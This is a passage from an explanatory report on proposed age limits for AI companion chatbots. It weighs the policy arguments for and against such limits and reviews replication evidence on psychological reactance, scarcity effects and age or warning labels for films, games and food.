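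The dissonance explanation is less secure than it used to be. Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a project in which 39 laboratories tested nearly 4,900 people with another classic method, getting them to act against their own beliefs. Sleegers et al. (2024), who ran the project, treat it as a failed replication in *When Replication Fails*. They did not repeat the toy experiment, so that experiment's result might hold even if the theory behind it is wrong.

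The speed-limit and toy experiments both show people coming to accept a restriction, but they have different implications for lawmakers. Laurin and colleagues would expect teenagers to value Pip less if they had no way to use it. Aronson and Carlsmith's explanation requires that teenagers could use it and choose not to. A face scan that nobody can beat might produce the first kind of acceptance but not the second. A pop-up that suggests taking a break could produce the second kind, provided the teenager takes the break. The preschoolers all obeyed, but only for ten minutes and with an adult due back at any moment, so a fifteen-year-old alone with her phone may not do the same.

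### Who wants to keep under-18s out

Campaigners for age limits mostly argue from harm, not from the psychology of forbidden things. *Protecting Children From Chatbot Companions* (Psychiatric Times, 2025) presents an open letter that about 1,200 people had signed by December 2025. In it, Frances, an emeritus professor of psychiatry at Duke University, Thoma, a clinical psychologist, and McLean, an AI and education researcher, argue that companions interfere with attachment, the bond through which children learn to empathize and handle their emotions. A chatbot that always agrees lets a child practice a kind of friendship that no person will offer her.

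The letter asks governments to ban AI companions for under-18s and to require real age verification. It also asks for limits on any general-purpose chatbot that minors can use, blocks on romantic content, and long-term memory off by default. Those demands would make it harder for a teenager to replace Pip with ChatGPT, which partly answers the objection that a ban would only move her to another chatbot.

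Politicians make similar arguments. When Governor Hochul signed New York's law, she said that no company should sell children chatbots "pretending to be their friend or more" (Stanciuc, *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*, 2026). Parents whose children had died by suicide or harmed themselves joined the senators who launched the GUARD Act (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, 2025). The possibility that a ban might make chatbots slightly more appealing is presumably a minor concern to these parents.

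Bernstein makes the fullest argument. She distinguishes three layers of harm: chatbots that encourage self-harm or sexually exploit minors, designs that make users dependent, and the loss of practice at human relationships. Most laws address only the first or second. Keeping minors away from companions addresses all three. She would call this a recall rather than a ban because, as with a faulty car, the company could bring the product back once it showed that a redesigned version was safe.

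Her case for acting quickly fits reactance theory well. Once children use companions regularly, she argues, norms and dependencies form, and any change becomes harder to absorb. A child who never starts has no companion to miss and little sense of losing a freedom. But calling the ban a recall signals to teenagers that it is temporary, and if Laurin and colleagues are right, that gives them a reason to keep wanting Pip back. They might also be disappointed if Pip returned without its flattery and memory.

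### The case that users will go elsewhere

Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute opposes the GUARD Act and argues that limits would only move use elsewhere (*False GUARD*, Washington Examiner, 2026). Barkley expects only responsible American companies to obey the law. Facing fines of up to $100,000 per violation, they would exclude teenagers from anything that might count as a companion, perhaps even a maths tutor that offers encouragement. Foreign services, unmoderated open-source models and fly-by-night websites would then "become more attractive because they are accessible". In this account, worse services gain appeal only because better ones are closed to teenagers, which is not reactance.

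Whether this would do more harm than good depends on how many users move and how much worse their new service is. In the Pip example, 140 weekly users left, but only 50 of them moved to another chatbot. If everyone who stayed on Pip faced the same risk as before, the law would reduce total harm unless the new service was at least 2.8 times as harmful per user (140 ÷ 50). If all 140 had moved, the law would increase total harm even if the new service was only slightly worse than Pip.

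Barkley gives safety scores for the major services but not for the foreign and open-source ones he expects teenagers to use if they are shut out. On KORA, a benchmark of how safely chatbots treat children, an OpenAI model from May 2024 scored 37%, and one from March 2026 scored 71%. That is a good reason to think that teenagers now lose more by being shut out of the major services than they used to. In the Australian and American surveys, the most common alternative to a companion product is a general assistant from a large company, which may be safer than the companion.

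The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank in Washington, opposes bans. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, calls age verification and blanket bans ineffective ideas borrowed from social media policy, and recommends parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) argues that a ban would deprive young people of support that is available at any hour. But a ban that doesn't keep teenagers off companions can't deprive them of much support, so these objections can both be true only if some teenagers obey the ban and lose support while others get around it.

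In the Oxford response to the British plan, Reinecke and colleagues worry that bans and age checks take away young people's agency without giving companies a reason to design better products. They would restrict human-like and engagement-maximising features for under-16s, whether or not a chatbot is romantic, and give young people a part in developing and testing AI systems. They do not predict that teenagers will move to worse services, but one of their findings helps the case for displacement. Many of the young people who worked with them turned to AI because it felt less risky than confiding in a parent, teacher or doctor. A ban on romantic role-play would not remove their need for a less risky way to confide.

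Some people who support age limits also worry that they may only move use elsewhere. In *We built AI friends but forgot the safeguards*, Blashki (2025), a Melbourne GP, welcomes Character.AI's decision to bar minors from open-ended chat but warns that without clear standards, education and accountability, the same story "will simply reappear under another name".

Users may also keep using the same companion and hide it. Even without a ban, fewer than half of the Australian parents whose child had used a companion knew about it. A teenager who is breaking a rule has another reason not to tell anyone when a conversation turns frightening. She also has a reason to lie to pollsters, so a survey could record a fall in use that never happened.

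### What attached users lose

Some users are attached to one companion, so they will neither evade a limit nor settle for another chatbot. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), based on interviews with users, found that people who were less attached to a platform saw switching as a possible response to harm, especially if they could take their conversation history with them. Limits are therefore likely to move the less attached users to other chatbots and to cause grief mainly among the more attached.

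Moving an AI companion to another service does not always work. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Companions Disappear*, studied discussions on the Chinese social network RedNote after China issued national rules on human-like AI services. Some users moved their companions to other services or tried to rebuild them, but found that saved conversations did not necessarily bring back the character they knew. The study was not designed to measure how common this was.

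Teenagers describe similar losses. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that software had classified as probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds. Some accepted age limits but described an abrupt ban as losing a way of coping. Knowing that the companion was artificial did not prevent grief. Bernstein cites the distress of adults whose companions changed as a reason to act before more people become attached, while opponents of bans can cite the same distress as a reason not to act at all. Both arguments are reasonable because they concern different groups, future users and present ones.

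### What the three views predict

Few of these writers make predictions precise enough to test, so the table shows what their arguments imply for a limit on one type of companion.

| | Forbidding companions adds to their appeal | Limits reduce use | Limits only move use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users | Some become curious and start | Fewer start | About as many start, but elsewhere |
| Current users | Want it more and try harder to keep it | Many stop, and come to care less | Switch, hide their use or grieve |
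| Total use | Rises if curiosity outweighs the added effort | Falls | Stays about the same |
| Place of use | Often the restricted service, by evasion | Less on the restricted service, with little increase elsewhere | General assistants and less careful services |

More than one column can be right about the same law, as in the Pip example.

Evidence could settle much of the disagreement. Researchers could survey the same teenagers before and after a law takes effect to see whether their desire for a companion grows, and whether it later fades, as rationalization predicts. Measuring use of general assistants as well as companion products could show whether total use falls or only moves, if researchers can find a way to detect hidden use. Tracking children who had never tried a companion would show whether a ban makes them more or less likely to start. Safety tests of the services that people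 move to would show whether moving leaves them worse off.

Researchers cannot determine from evidence whether a 17-year-old is entitled to a chatbot boyfriend, or how to weigh the grief of one user attached to a chatbot against protecting a child from ever starting to use one.

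## Which reactance findings survive repetition?

Predictions that restricting AI companions will backfire combine several claims that psychologists test separately. One is that controlling language makes people angry and argumentative. Another is that people want a thing more once they can't have it. A third is that young or defiant people react most strongly. Researchers have tested the claim about anger dozens of times, with fairly consistent results. The claim about wanting has better anecdotes but much weaker support from studies, and the argument that restrictions would make AI companions more appealing depends on it.

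### Controlling language

In 2005, communication researchers James Dillard and Lijiang Shen introduced a way to measure reactance. Students read forceful or mild health messages about flossing or drinking, then reported how angry they felt and wrote down what they were thinking. Anger and critical thoughts were so closely connected that Dillard and Shen treated them as parts of one reaction. Stephen Rains came to the same view in a 2013 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many studies.

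Newer meta-analyses confirm that wording matters. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) pools 33 studies from 2005 to 2024. Messages that threatened readers' freedom made them angrier than milder messages, by about 0.4 standard deviations (r = 0.21), and prompted more critical thoughts, by about 0.35 (r = 0.17). Stressing the harms of ignoring the advice rather than the benefits of following it made no clear difference. So a reminder could probably warn a teenager about lost sleep without annoying her more than one about the benefits of sleep, as long as it didn't order her to go to bed.

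Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, analysed 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants and found much the same pattern, although the results varied a lot between studies. Petrova (2026), in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, reports that messages with more forceful features, such as "must" or exclamation marks, did not reliably provoke a stronger reaction than messages with fewer. She also reports that readers who felt more reactance were only slightly less persuaded.

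Forceful wording may reduce persuasion only slightly. *Message effects on psychological reactance* reports a correlation of −0.23 between anger and persuasion. If forceful wording put people off only by making them angry, its correlation with persuasion would be its correlation with anger (0.21) multiplied by −0.23, or about −0.05. That is a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. The true effect could be larger, because critical thoughts also play a part, or smaller, because people who already disagree with a message are more likely to get angry at it.

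These analyses also compare forceful messages with gentle ones rather than with no message. A pop-up that orders a teenager to log off may persuade her less than a polite one would, but still get her off the app sooner than no pop-up. An experiment needs a group that receives no message to show a boomerang effect.

In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) tested how people react to advice from a chatbot. They asked 158 people to imagine planning something unwise, such as a meal of burger, fries and coke, and to tell the chatbot about it. The chatbot bluntly told some of them what not to do and what to do instead, and politely asked others whether they had considered an alternative. The blunt version provoked more reactance and made people less willing to follow the advice, but people found the polite version dull. A third version, in which the chatbot pretended to let its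 disapproval slip and then corrected itself, fell between the other two in persuasiveness, and people found it funnier and more surprising.

California's law requires a reminder every three hours, so the polite wording looks like the safer choice. But people may find a boring reminder easy to ignore after a few evenings. The participants in the experiment also had no history with the chatbot. A teenager might react very differently to "you should stop now" when it comes from a character she has talked to for a year.

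### Romeo and Juliet

Richard Driscoll, Keith Davis and Milton Lipetz provided the best-known evidence that opposition makes love stronger. In 1972 they reported on two surveys of 140 married and dating couples in Colorado. According to In-Mind's *Does parental disapproval lead to love or dissolution?*, the surveys were six to ten months apart. Couples who reported increasing interference from their parents also reported growing more in love. Driscoll and colleagues called this the Romeo and Juliet effect.

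Even taken at face value, the result had another explanation, which is that love could have led to the parents' interference rather than the reverse. A couple who are growing closer may start to talk about marriage, which gives their parents more reason to interfere.

Later researchers mostly failed to find the effect. UC Davis' *Relationships Shaped by Family, Friends* describes a study in which Susan Sprecher and Diane Felmlee followed about 100 couples for a year and a half. People who felt more approval from family and friends reported more love, and there was no sign that opposition helped. But most of the later researchers asked about approval, while Driscoll and colleagues had asked about interference, so a defender of the effect could say that nobody had really repeated their work.

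Sinclair, Hood and Wright (2014), in *Revisiting the Romeo and Juliet Effect*, met that objection by using the original questions, such as how often a person's partner had called that person's parents a bad influence. They preregistered the study by publishing their plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. They recruited people in relationships through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, and surveyed them twice, three to four months apart. The final sample was 396 people.

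Sinclair and colleagues did not reproduce the 1972 finding that couples reported more love when their parents interfered more. In their study, people who reported more interference reported less love, commitment and trust, and were more critical of their partners. When interference from parents increased, love did not. The study did reproduce two less famous results from 1972, that dating couples whose parents interfered more came to trust each other less and criticize each other more.

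Sinclair and colleagues also pooled 22 studies, including their own. In the 11 that measured love, people whose families and friends approved of the relationship were more in love, by 0.49 on a scale almost identical to d. The figure was 0.32 for family approval alone.

The replication is a limited guide to teenagers because its participants averaged nearly 32 years old and about half were married. Few parents can forbid a relationship at that age. Parents may also disapprove mostly of partners who deserve it, which could hide a small boost from opposition. Driscoll replied in a commentary, *Romeo and Juliet through a narrow window*. FORRT's *Parental interference and romantic love*, an entry in an online atlas of repeat studies, lists this replication as the only one of the 1972 study and classes it as failed.

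A few results do give Driscoll some support. In 1983, Malcolm Parks and colleagues found that people whose families and friends mildly disapproved were more in love than people facing neutral opinions or strong disapproval. Felmlee, who had found no such effect with Sprecher, later found that parental disapproval made couples less likely to break up, but only when their friends approved. UC Davis' *Parents and Friends Have Opposite Effects on Young Lovers*, which announced her later study, predicted that parents' attempts to influence their children's choice would backfire. That claim is broader than her finding, which depended on the friends' approval.

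If friends matter that much, what a girl's classmates think of her chatbot boyfriend could affect her more than what her parents or the government think. The effect of a ban would also be hard to predict, because a ban might make chatbot romance seem either daring or embarrassing to her classmates.

### Cookies in a jar

Worchel, Lee and Adewole reported a famous experiment on scarcity in *Effects of Supply and Demand on Ratings of Object Value* (1975). They gave women students at the University of North Carolina a chocolate chip cookie from a jar that held either ten cookies or two. In some sessions, a second experimenter replaced a full jar with a nearly empty one. He explained either that other students had eaten more than he expected or that he had taken the wrong jar by accident.

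The students rated how much they would like to eat more of the cookies, from 1 for "very much" to 9 for "not at all". Those whose jar held two cookies throughout averaged about 4.2, compared with 5.6 for those whose jar held ten, a very large effect of about 1.1 standard deviations. Students who saw the supply shrink were even keener to eat more, especially when they thought the cookies were popular. But the cookies tasted no better to any group. By analogy, curiosity about a scarce chatbot might get a child to try it without making her enjoy the conversation or come back.

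Worchel and colleagues worried that students might have guessed the purpose of the study and tried to produce the expected result, so they repeated part of it with 68 new students and questioned them closely afterwards. Thirteen had guessed the purpose, and they tended to rate the cookies in the opposite way to what the theory predicts. Scarcity had no effect when these students were included, but the original pattern returned when they were excluded. Worchel and colleagues concluded that guessing could not explain their first result.

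The repeat can also be read as weaker support for the theory. In the first experiment, students who had two cookies throughout found them more attractive and wanted more of them than students who had ten, but the groups did not differ significantly on how much the cookies should cost. In the second, with the 13 removed, the groups differed significantly only on cost. If a difference on any of several ratings counts as support for the theory, it is more likely to find support by chance.

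Shops use scarcity to sell things, so marketing researchers have tested it far more than anyone has tested parental interference. *Scarcity tactics in marketing* (Barton, Zlatevska and Oppewal, 2022) pooled 416 results from 131 studies. Scarcity raised products' desirability by 0.25 standard deviations and people's inclination to buy them by 0.31. The desirability figure comes from 52 results with 6,650 participants, so it is far more dependable than the effect found in the single cookie-jar experiment, and it is less than a quarter as large.

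But the studies that Barton and colleagues pooled were about limited editions, empty shelves and one-day sales, not legal bans. Shoppers can infer from an empty shelf that other people liked the product, and scarcity's largest effect, 0.71, was on how popular people thought a product was. *A Meta-Analysis on the Effects of Product Scarcity* likewise finds that people are more likely to buy something scarce when the cause is high demand than when it is restricted supply. An age limit on Pip instead suggests that adults think it is bad for children, which will attract some children and put others off.

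Barton and colleagues found that restricted supply was the most effective kind of scarcity for selling experiences, as opposed to objects. This supports the case for backfire, because an AI companion is much closer to an experience. They also describe a 1991 meta-analysis by Michael Lynn that did include legal restrictions, on pornography, alcohol and drugs. Lynn found that scarcity raised perceived value by about 0.24 standard deviations (a correlation of 0.12), but this figure combines legal restrictions with ordinary shortages.

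### Forbidden food

Researchers can experimentally restrict which snacks children eat, whereas they can't randomly assign people disapproving parents. In 1999, Jennifer Fisher and Leann Birch reported that preschoolers talked about a snack more and asked for it more when their access to it was limited. In the second of their two experiments, the children also ate more of it once they were allowed to. In Esther Jansen and colleagues' 2007 study, *Do not eat the red food!*, children ate relatively more of a snack after an adult had prohibited it.

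In a 2014 follow-up, Brandi Rollins, Birch and colleagues found that children's responses to food restriction varied with their temperament, how rewarding they found food, and how strictly their parents usually restricted it.

How an adult words the rule may also matter. *Taming the white bear* cites an experiment in which people wanted a food relatively more after an experimenter forbade it. People told to avoid the food but to "feel free" to eat it if they needed to showed no such increase.

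Experiments with food provide the best evidence that forbidding something can make people want it more. But they are small, the restrictions are short, and some of the results measure what children do after an adult lifts the rule. An age limit on AI companions would lift at eighteen, so the nearest equivalent would be a burst of use after that birthday, years after most of the children had first heard of the app. A teenager without a chatbot can also find something else to do more easily than a hungry child in front of a snack.

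### Why early effects shrink

Part of the gap between the effect of 1.1 for the cookies and 0.25 for scarce products in general is to be expected, because the cookie experiment was small. Its simplest comparison was between 21 women with two cookies throughout and 23 with ten. With groups that small, a difference has to reach about 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.25, any significant result in the right direction would be at least 2.4 times the true size.

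Suppose that 100 laboratories ran this comparison and the true effect was 0.25. About 13 would get a significant result, and nearly all of those would greatly overestimate the effect. If journals published only those 13, readers would see a large effect that seemed to be confirmed repeatedly. A laboratory would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.25.

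False positives are also more likely when researchers can choose among several measures. If there is no real effect, four independent ratings, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, give a 19% chance that at least one will be significant. The chance is lower when the ratings are correlated, as ratings of the same cookie are, but it rises if researchers also decide after seeing the data which participants to exclude.

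Meta-analyses do not fully solve these problems, because they depend on what journals chose to publish. Barton and colleagues estimated that it would take 1,112 unpublished studies showing no effect to make their desirability result non-significant. This makes it unlikely that scarcity has no effect, but the estimate doesn't correct for exaggerated results in the published studies, so the true effect may well be below 0.25.

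Psychologists have seen the same thing in a neighbouring field, also called scarcity research, which studies people who are short of money or other resources. Collins, in *Replicating scarcity*, describes a project that repeated 20 of its studies with 2.5 times as many participants. Only four gave a significant result, and six found effects in the opposite direction. *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*, the paper that reports the project, also describes some strong successes. These studies are not about scarce products, so they don't count directly against the cookie result, but they are a warning that many findings in this kind of literature can fail to replicate. According to FORRT, even the effects that replicate across social science are about half as large as in the original studies.

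### The studies nobody has repeated

No one seems to have directly replicated the experiments on which Brehm's theory first rested. FORRT's *Studies published in the 1970s* lists 64 studies from that decade, but not the toy-barrier, Miami detergent-ban or cookie-jar studies. The record experiment is from 1966, too early for that list. The later German experiment with teenagers also took away records, but it was a new study built on the same idea, and researchers who change a procedure can blame the change if they don't get the original result.

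As FORRT points out, a missing entry means only that nobody has indexed an attempt to repeat a finding, not that the finding has failed. But these studies had the weaknesses that make early effects shrink, so their results deserve less confidence than their fame suggests. Repeating the record experiment with streaming subscriptions and a few hundred students would be cheap, and more useful than another study of forceful wording.

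### Feeling restricted without wanting more

Many modern experiments measure only how restricted people feel. That is risky, because people can feel very restricted without wanting what they are denied. Besides its candy experiment, *Taming the white bear* reports one in which researchers asked 22 students to make up an online password without using an asterisk and gave 21 others no such rule. On a nine-point scale, the first group rated the restriction on their freedom to use asterisks at 6.1, and the second at 2.2. The difference was 1.57 standard deviations, compared with 0.45 for the ban on candy.

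Presumably nobody wanted an asterisk more afterward. If surveyed, a large majority of teenagers would probably say that a ban on AI companions restricts them, but their answers would be very weak evidence of whether they want a companion more than before.

Forbidding something may also keep it on people's minds without making it more attractive. In another experiment from the same paper, 171 students tried not to think of a white bear. About half were also told to feel free to think of it if they needed to. The students without that permission said the bear took up more of their attention (5.5 against 4.8 on a seven-point scale). If news about a ban has a similar effect, more children may think about companions for a while, and researchers who survey them during that time could mistake their preoccupation for desire.

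### Who reacts most

The evidence that teenagers are especially prone to reactance is weaker than the common claim suggests. Sung-Mook Hong and colleagues reported in 1994 that older adults scored lower on a questionnaire of trait reactance. But a study that compares people of different ages at one time can't separate the effects of age from those of generation, and a difference between adults of 20 and 50 doesn't show that 14-year-olds react more than 20-year-olds.

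Ma and colleagues found that the effects they studied varied in strength with age, gender and type of sample. Petrova adds that reactance may have reduced persuasion more among men than among women. This is consistent with the 1977 toy experiment, in which girls did not respond to the high barrier as boys did. If the difference is real, a forceful warning about AI companions might provoke more reactance in boys than in girls.

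Trait reactance has a better record, though the evidence comes from psychotherapy. *Adapting psychotherapy to patient reactance level* pools 13 controlled studies with 1,208 patients. Highly reactant patients did better when their therapists were less directive, with an effect of 0.79 standard deviations. This is strong evidence that such people respond badly to being pushed, and it fits the finding that compulsory vaccination provoked more reactance only in people high in the trait. But it doesn't show that forbidding something makes them want it more.

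The research on couples also suggests that people who resist disapproval may be independent rather than defiant. In-Mind describes studies by Colleen Sinclair and a co-author that separated a wish to make one's own decisions from a wish to do the opposite of what others say. The wish for independence protected relationships from disapproval, but defiance did not. A teenager who wants to make her own decisions might ignore a ban on companions if she already has one she likes, but that wish gives her no reason to start using one just because the government disapproves.

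The table grades each claim. "Repeated" means that many studies agree on the direction of the effect, not that its size is settled.

| Claim | Best evidence | Effect size | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forceful wording causes anger and critical thoughts | *Message effects on psychological reactance*, 33 studies | About 0.4 (anger) and 0.35 (thoughts) | Repeated |
| People who feel reactance are less persuaded | *Message effects on psychological reactance*; Ma and colleagues | Correlation of −0.23 for anger | Repeated, but anger may be partly a result of disagreement |
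| Interference from parents makes love stronger | Sinclair and colleagues, 396 people and a 22-study meta-analysis | None found; approval goes with more love, by 0.49 | Failed |
| Scarce products are more desirable | Barton and colleagues, 52 results | 0.25, probably overstated | Repeated for shopping, not for legal bans |
| Forbidden food becomes more desirable | Fisher and Birch, and small follow-ups | No dependable estimate | Mixed |
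| Removing an option makes it more attractive | The original record, barrier and detergent studies | No estimate from a direct replication | Untested |
| People high in trait reactance respond worse to pressure | *Adapting psychotherapy to patient reactance level*, 13 studies | 0.79 for results of therapy | Repeated in therapy, untested for bans |
| Teenagers react more than adults | Comparisons of adults of different ages | No dependable estimate | Untested |

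## Do warnings and age labels attract people?

Psychologists have tested labels far more often than bans, because they can easily print a warning on half the film descriptions in a study but can't outlaw the film for half the students. Some have drawn conclusions about bans from these studies, which is a big step because people remain free to ignore a label. The research applies more directly to the mildest limits on AI companions, such as warnings, reminders and adults-only ratings in app stores.

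### Labels on invented films and games

In the best-known experiments, from 1996, Brad Bushman and Angela Stack gave American college students short descriptions of invented television films and asked how much they wanted to watch each one. Wren summarises the three experiments in *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit*. In the first, warning labels made students more interested in violent films, especially if the warning came from the Surgeon General, the US government's leading spokesperson on public health. In the second, the warnings appealed most to people with high trait reactance. In the third, students were more interested in a violent film if its label advised "viewer discretion" than if it only mentioned the violence.

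In 2006, Bushman extended this last comparison to 900 people aged 9 to 77. *Forbidden or Promising Fruit?* (Decock and Van Looy, 2011) reports that his results were similar, with warning labels making violent programmes more attractive than either information labels or no label did.

The effect may depend on age and sex. Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof (2012), in *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents*, describe a 2003 meta-analysis in which Bushman and Joanne Cantor found that labels put off children under eight, attracted older children and young people up to about 22, and put off older adults. The average effect size was 0.25 among males and 0.003 among females. If that is right, an adults-only rating on Pip would make it slightly more attractive to teenage boys and have almost no effect on teenage girls.

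In a 2009 study, Marije Nije Bijvank, Elly Konijn and colleagues gave 310 Dutch children aged 7 to 17 descriptions of twelve invented video games, half of them violent, with age or violence labels. The higher the age on the label, the more the children wanted to play. In a Reuters report published by Fox News, Konijn said this was true even of seven- and eight-year-olds, which is unexpected given the 2003 meta-analysis. Violence labels attracted boys in particular, according to HealthDay, and children with high trait reactance found them more attractive than other children did. The researchers concluded that nobody should forbid video games, because forbidden games would become "unspeakably desirable". But the children were responding to descriptions of invented games, and nobody had forbidden them to play any.

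At Ghent University, Decock and Van Looy used game covers instead of descriptions. They showed 20 under-18s and 21 adults 240 pairs of invented PlayStation covers and gave them five seconds per pair to pick the game they would rather buy or play. There were six covers, each in four versions: with no label, an 18+ label, a violence label, or a skull-and-bones label the researchers had made up.

Each version appeared 20 times. Under-18s picked labelled versions about 1.4 more times out of 20 than unlabelled ones, while labels made no difference to adults. The cover picture mattered much more. Participants picked dark covers, such as an alien looming over a ruined city, about eight more times out of 20 than soft ones, such as a panda pushing a soap bubble. With only 41 participants, the exact figures are unreliable, and the paper is inconsistent about which labels significantly attracted under-18s.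 But the estimates would have to be far off for labels to matter as much as the picture.

### Labels on real covers

Bushman printed his labels in bold capitals between asterisks, below a one-paragraph description of an unfamiliar film, so participants had little other information. Gosselt and colleagues suspected that the prominent labels and the lack of other information had together produced the attraction. They therefore showed 657 Dutch pupils the covers of real but little-known DVDs and games, with the official symbols in their normal size and place.

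The pupils, aged 9 to 11 or 13 to 15, each rated ten covers on a laptop. The researchers had altered six of the covers. Depending on the group, these six had no age label or a label for all ages, 12 and over, or 16 and over. Half the groups also saw three symbols warning of violence, sex and bad language.

The age labels made almost no difference to the pupils' ratings. On a ten-point scale, products averaged 6.00 without an age label, 6.02 with one the pupil was old enough for, and 6.01 with one the pupil was too young for. The study had an 85% chance of detecting an effect of 0.13, the smallest in the 2003 meta-analysis. The labels also did not attract the 270 pupils who scored relatively high on both reactance and sensation-seeking, the group in which the theory most clearly predicts an effect.

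The content symbols made the products slightly less appealing to the younger pupils, who rated them 6.12 with the symbols and 6.45 without, but made no difference to the older pupils. At least some of the younger pupils must therefore have noticed the symbols, which partly answers the objection that pupils may have missed such small symbols.

A stronger objection is that the pupils in a preliminary test were not very eager to watch or play any of these titles, and the pupils in the experiment rated them alone. A label might matter more on a game that everyone at school is talking about, because a child can impress friends by having played it.

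Gosselt and colleagues also reviewed nine earlier experiments and noticed that the results tended to vary with the materials used. In 1992, for example, Simmons showed 65 college students a list of nine rock albums. Students who read that one of them was the only album "declared legally obscene in Great Britain" ranked it higher than students who were not told this. The same year, Christenson showed 145 American pupils real album covers with an ordinary "Parental Advisory" sticker, and the sticker made the albums less attractive.

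| Experiment | What participants saw | What labels did |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons, 1992 | A list of album titles and a sentence about obscenity | Attracted |
| Christenson, 1992 | Real album covers with a normal sticker | Put off |
| Bushman and Stack, 1996; Bushman, 2006 | Short descriptions of invented films, labels in capitals and asterisks | Attracted |
| Nije Bijvank and colleagues, 2009 | Short descriptions of invented games with official symbols | Attracted |
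| Decock and Van Looy | Invented game covers | Attracted under-18s only |
| Gosselt and colleagues | Real DVD and game covers with official symbols | No effect, or slightly put off ages 9 to 11 |

The pattern has exceptions. The Ghent covers looked fairly realistic, and labels still attracted the under-18s. In 1980 Bruce Austin found no attraction among 65 teenagers who read long synopses of invented films with the rating in a line at the end. But the pattern makes sense, because the less people know about a product, the more a label can change their idea of it. In an app store, a companion's age rating is a small symbol among screenshots, reviews and a description, so it probably resembles the Dutch covers. A headline about the government banning a chatbot that a child has never heard of is more like the capitals and asterisks.

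### Forbidden, or merely interesting

An 18 rating on a film poster discourages a fourteen-year-old from watching, but it also suggests to him that the film contains sex or violence. If he now wants to see it, he may just want to see sex or violence. Reactance would then not explain his interest, and an advertisement that mentioned the same scenes might have attracted him just as much. Decock and Van Looy call this possibility "promising fruit".

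In television audiences, the effect of a warning is easily confused with the appeal of the content it describes. In 1977, Herman and Leyens reported that films broadcast in Belgium with content advisories drew larger audiences than films without them. Viewers may have watched because they resented the advice, or films with sexual content may attract more people even without an advisory.

If forbidding something makes it attractive, any age limit on romantic chatbots would make them more appealing, however the government words it. If the content is the attraction, the main danger is that children can use a rating to find chatbots that will flirt with them. A government could reduce that danger by hiding adults-only chatbots from children's searches instead of displaying them with an 18 label.

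Comparing warning labels with information labels is one way to separate the explanations. Both reveal that a film is violent, but only the warning adds advice. The two labels should increase interest equally if the violence attracts people, but only the warning should increase it if people are reacting to being told what to do. Bushman found that only the warning increased interest among his 900 participants.

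The comparison is clever, but it doesn't separate the effect of advice from the effect of information, because people may infer that a film is more violent if the Surgeon General warns them about it than if a label merely mentions "some violence". Decock and Van Looy also point out that Bushman put no labels on non-violent programmes. If prohibition is attractive in itself, a warning should make a non-violent programme, such as one about gardening, more tempting too.

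Decock and Van Looy instead compared people of different ages. A fifteen-year-old and a twenty-year-old can both infer from an 18+ label that a game is probably violent, but the label rules out the game only for the fifteen-year-old. Since labels attracted only the under-18s, Decock and Van Looy concluded that prohibition explained the attraction better than content did.

Two of the researchers' other results count against reactance. The violence label, which sets no minimum age, attracted under-18s at least as much as the 18+ label did, so the researchers accept that reactance can't be the full explanation. Labels also made only the soft covers more attractive. A violence label adds surprising information about a game with a cartoon Red Riding Hood on its cover, but almost none about a game whose cover shows warriors ready for battle. We would expect this result if children used the labels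 to find out what was in the box, although the dark covers may already have been so popular that they had little room to gain. The adults' indifference to the labels can also be explained without reactance. They preferred dark covers less strongly than the under-18s did, so they may have cared less about finding violent games.

### Wanting the cheese and eating something else

A third approach is to label a product whose risks people already know. Bushman (1998), in *Effects of Warning and Information Labels on Consumption*, chose cream cheese, because most people know that fatty food is bad for the heart. He offered 360 students full-fat, reduced-fat and fat-free versions. A third of them saw no labels, a third saw a label giving the percentage of calories from fat, and a third saw the same label with a warning from the Surgeon General about heart disease. The students rated how much they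 wanted to taste each cheese, then picked one to eat on a small bagel.

Compared with students who saw the information label, those who saw no label wanted the full-fat cheese more, by 0.27 standard deviations. Those who saw the warning also wanted it more, by 0.18, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Bushman took this as a sign of reactance and wrote that warning people about fatty products had only made them want to eat such products more.

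Students who saw the warning wanted the full-fat cream cheese more than students who saw the information label, but not more than students who saw no label. Stating the fat content reduced desire, and adding a warning may have cancelled that reduction.

Students who saw either label chose to eat lower-fat cheeses than students who saw no label, and the two effects were almost the same size (0.24 standard deviations for the warning and 0.22 for the information label). Students who saw the warning wanted the full-fat cheese about as much as the others did, but more of them ate something else. Bushman suggested that this was easy because they had a reasonably good alternative at no extra cost.

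Wanting to watch a film doesn't always lead to choosing it, which is a good reason to be cautious about the experiments with invented films. Participants can give a forbidden-sounding film a high rating without having to spend two hours watching it or explain it to their parents. They also rate films one at a time, whereas someone choosing what to watch must compare the film with everything else on that evening, and a small rise in its appeal may not be enough for them to pick it. The Ghent participants did have to choose, but only between pictures of games they could never play.

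*Marketing Violence* (Hamilton, 1994) analysed 2,295 films that American networks showed in prime time between 1987 and 1993, including 44 with a notice advising viewer discretion. After allowing for other influences on audience size, Hamilton found that fewer children aged two to eleven watched the films with notices, while teenage and adult audiences did not clearly change. Parents of small children probably changed the channel, so we can't tell much from the figures about what the children wanted. If the notices had attracted many teenagers, the ratings should have shown an increase, but 44 films are too few to rule out a small effect.

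### Resenting a warning and following it

Cigarette packets are a much tougher test than film posters, because smokers see the same warnings many times a day for years and often resent them. *Does Reactance against Cigarette Warning Labels Matter?* (Cho, Thrasher and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 4,072 adult smokers in Australia, Canada, Mexico and the United States every four months. The smokers looked at their own country's warnings and rated how angry, annoyed and irritated the warnings made them. Four months later, they said whether they had tried to quit.

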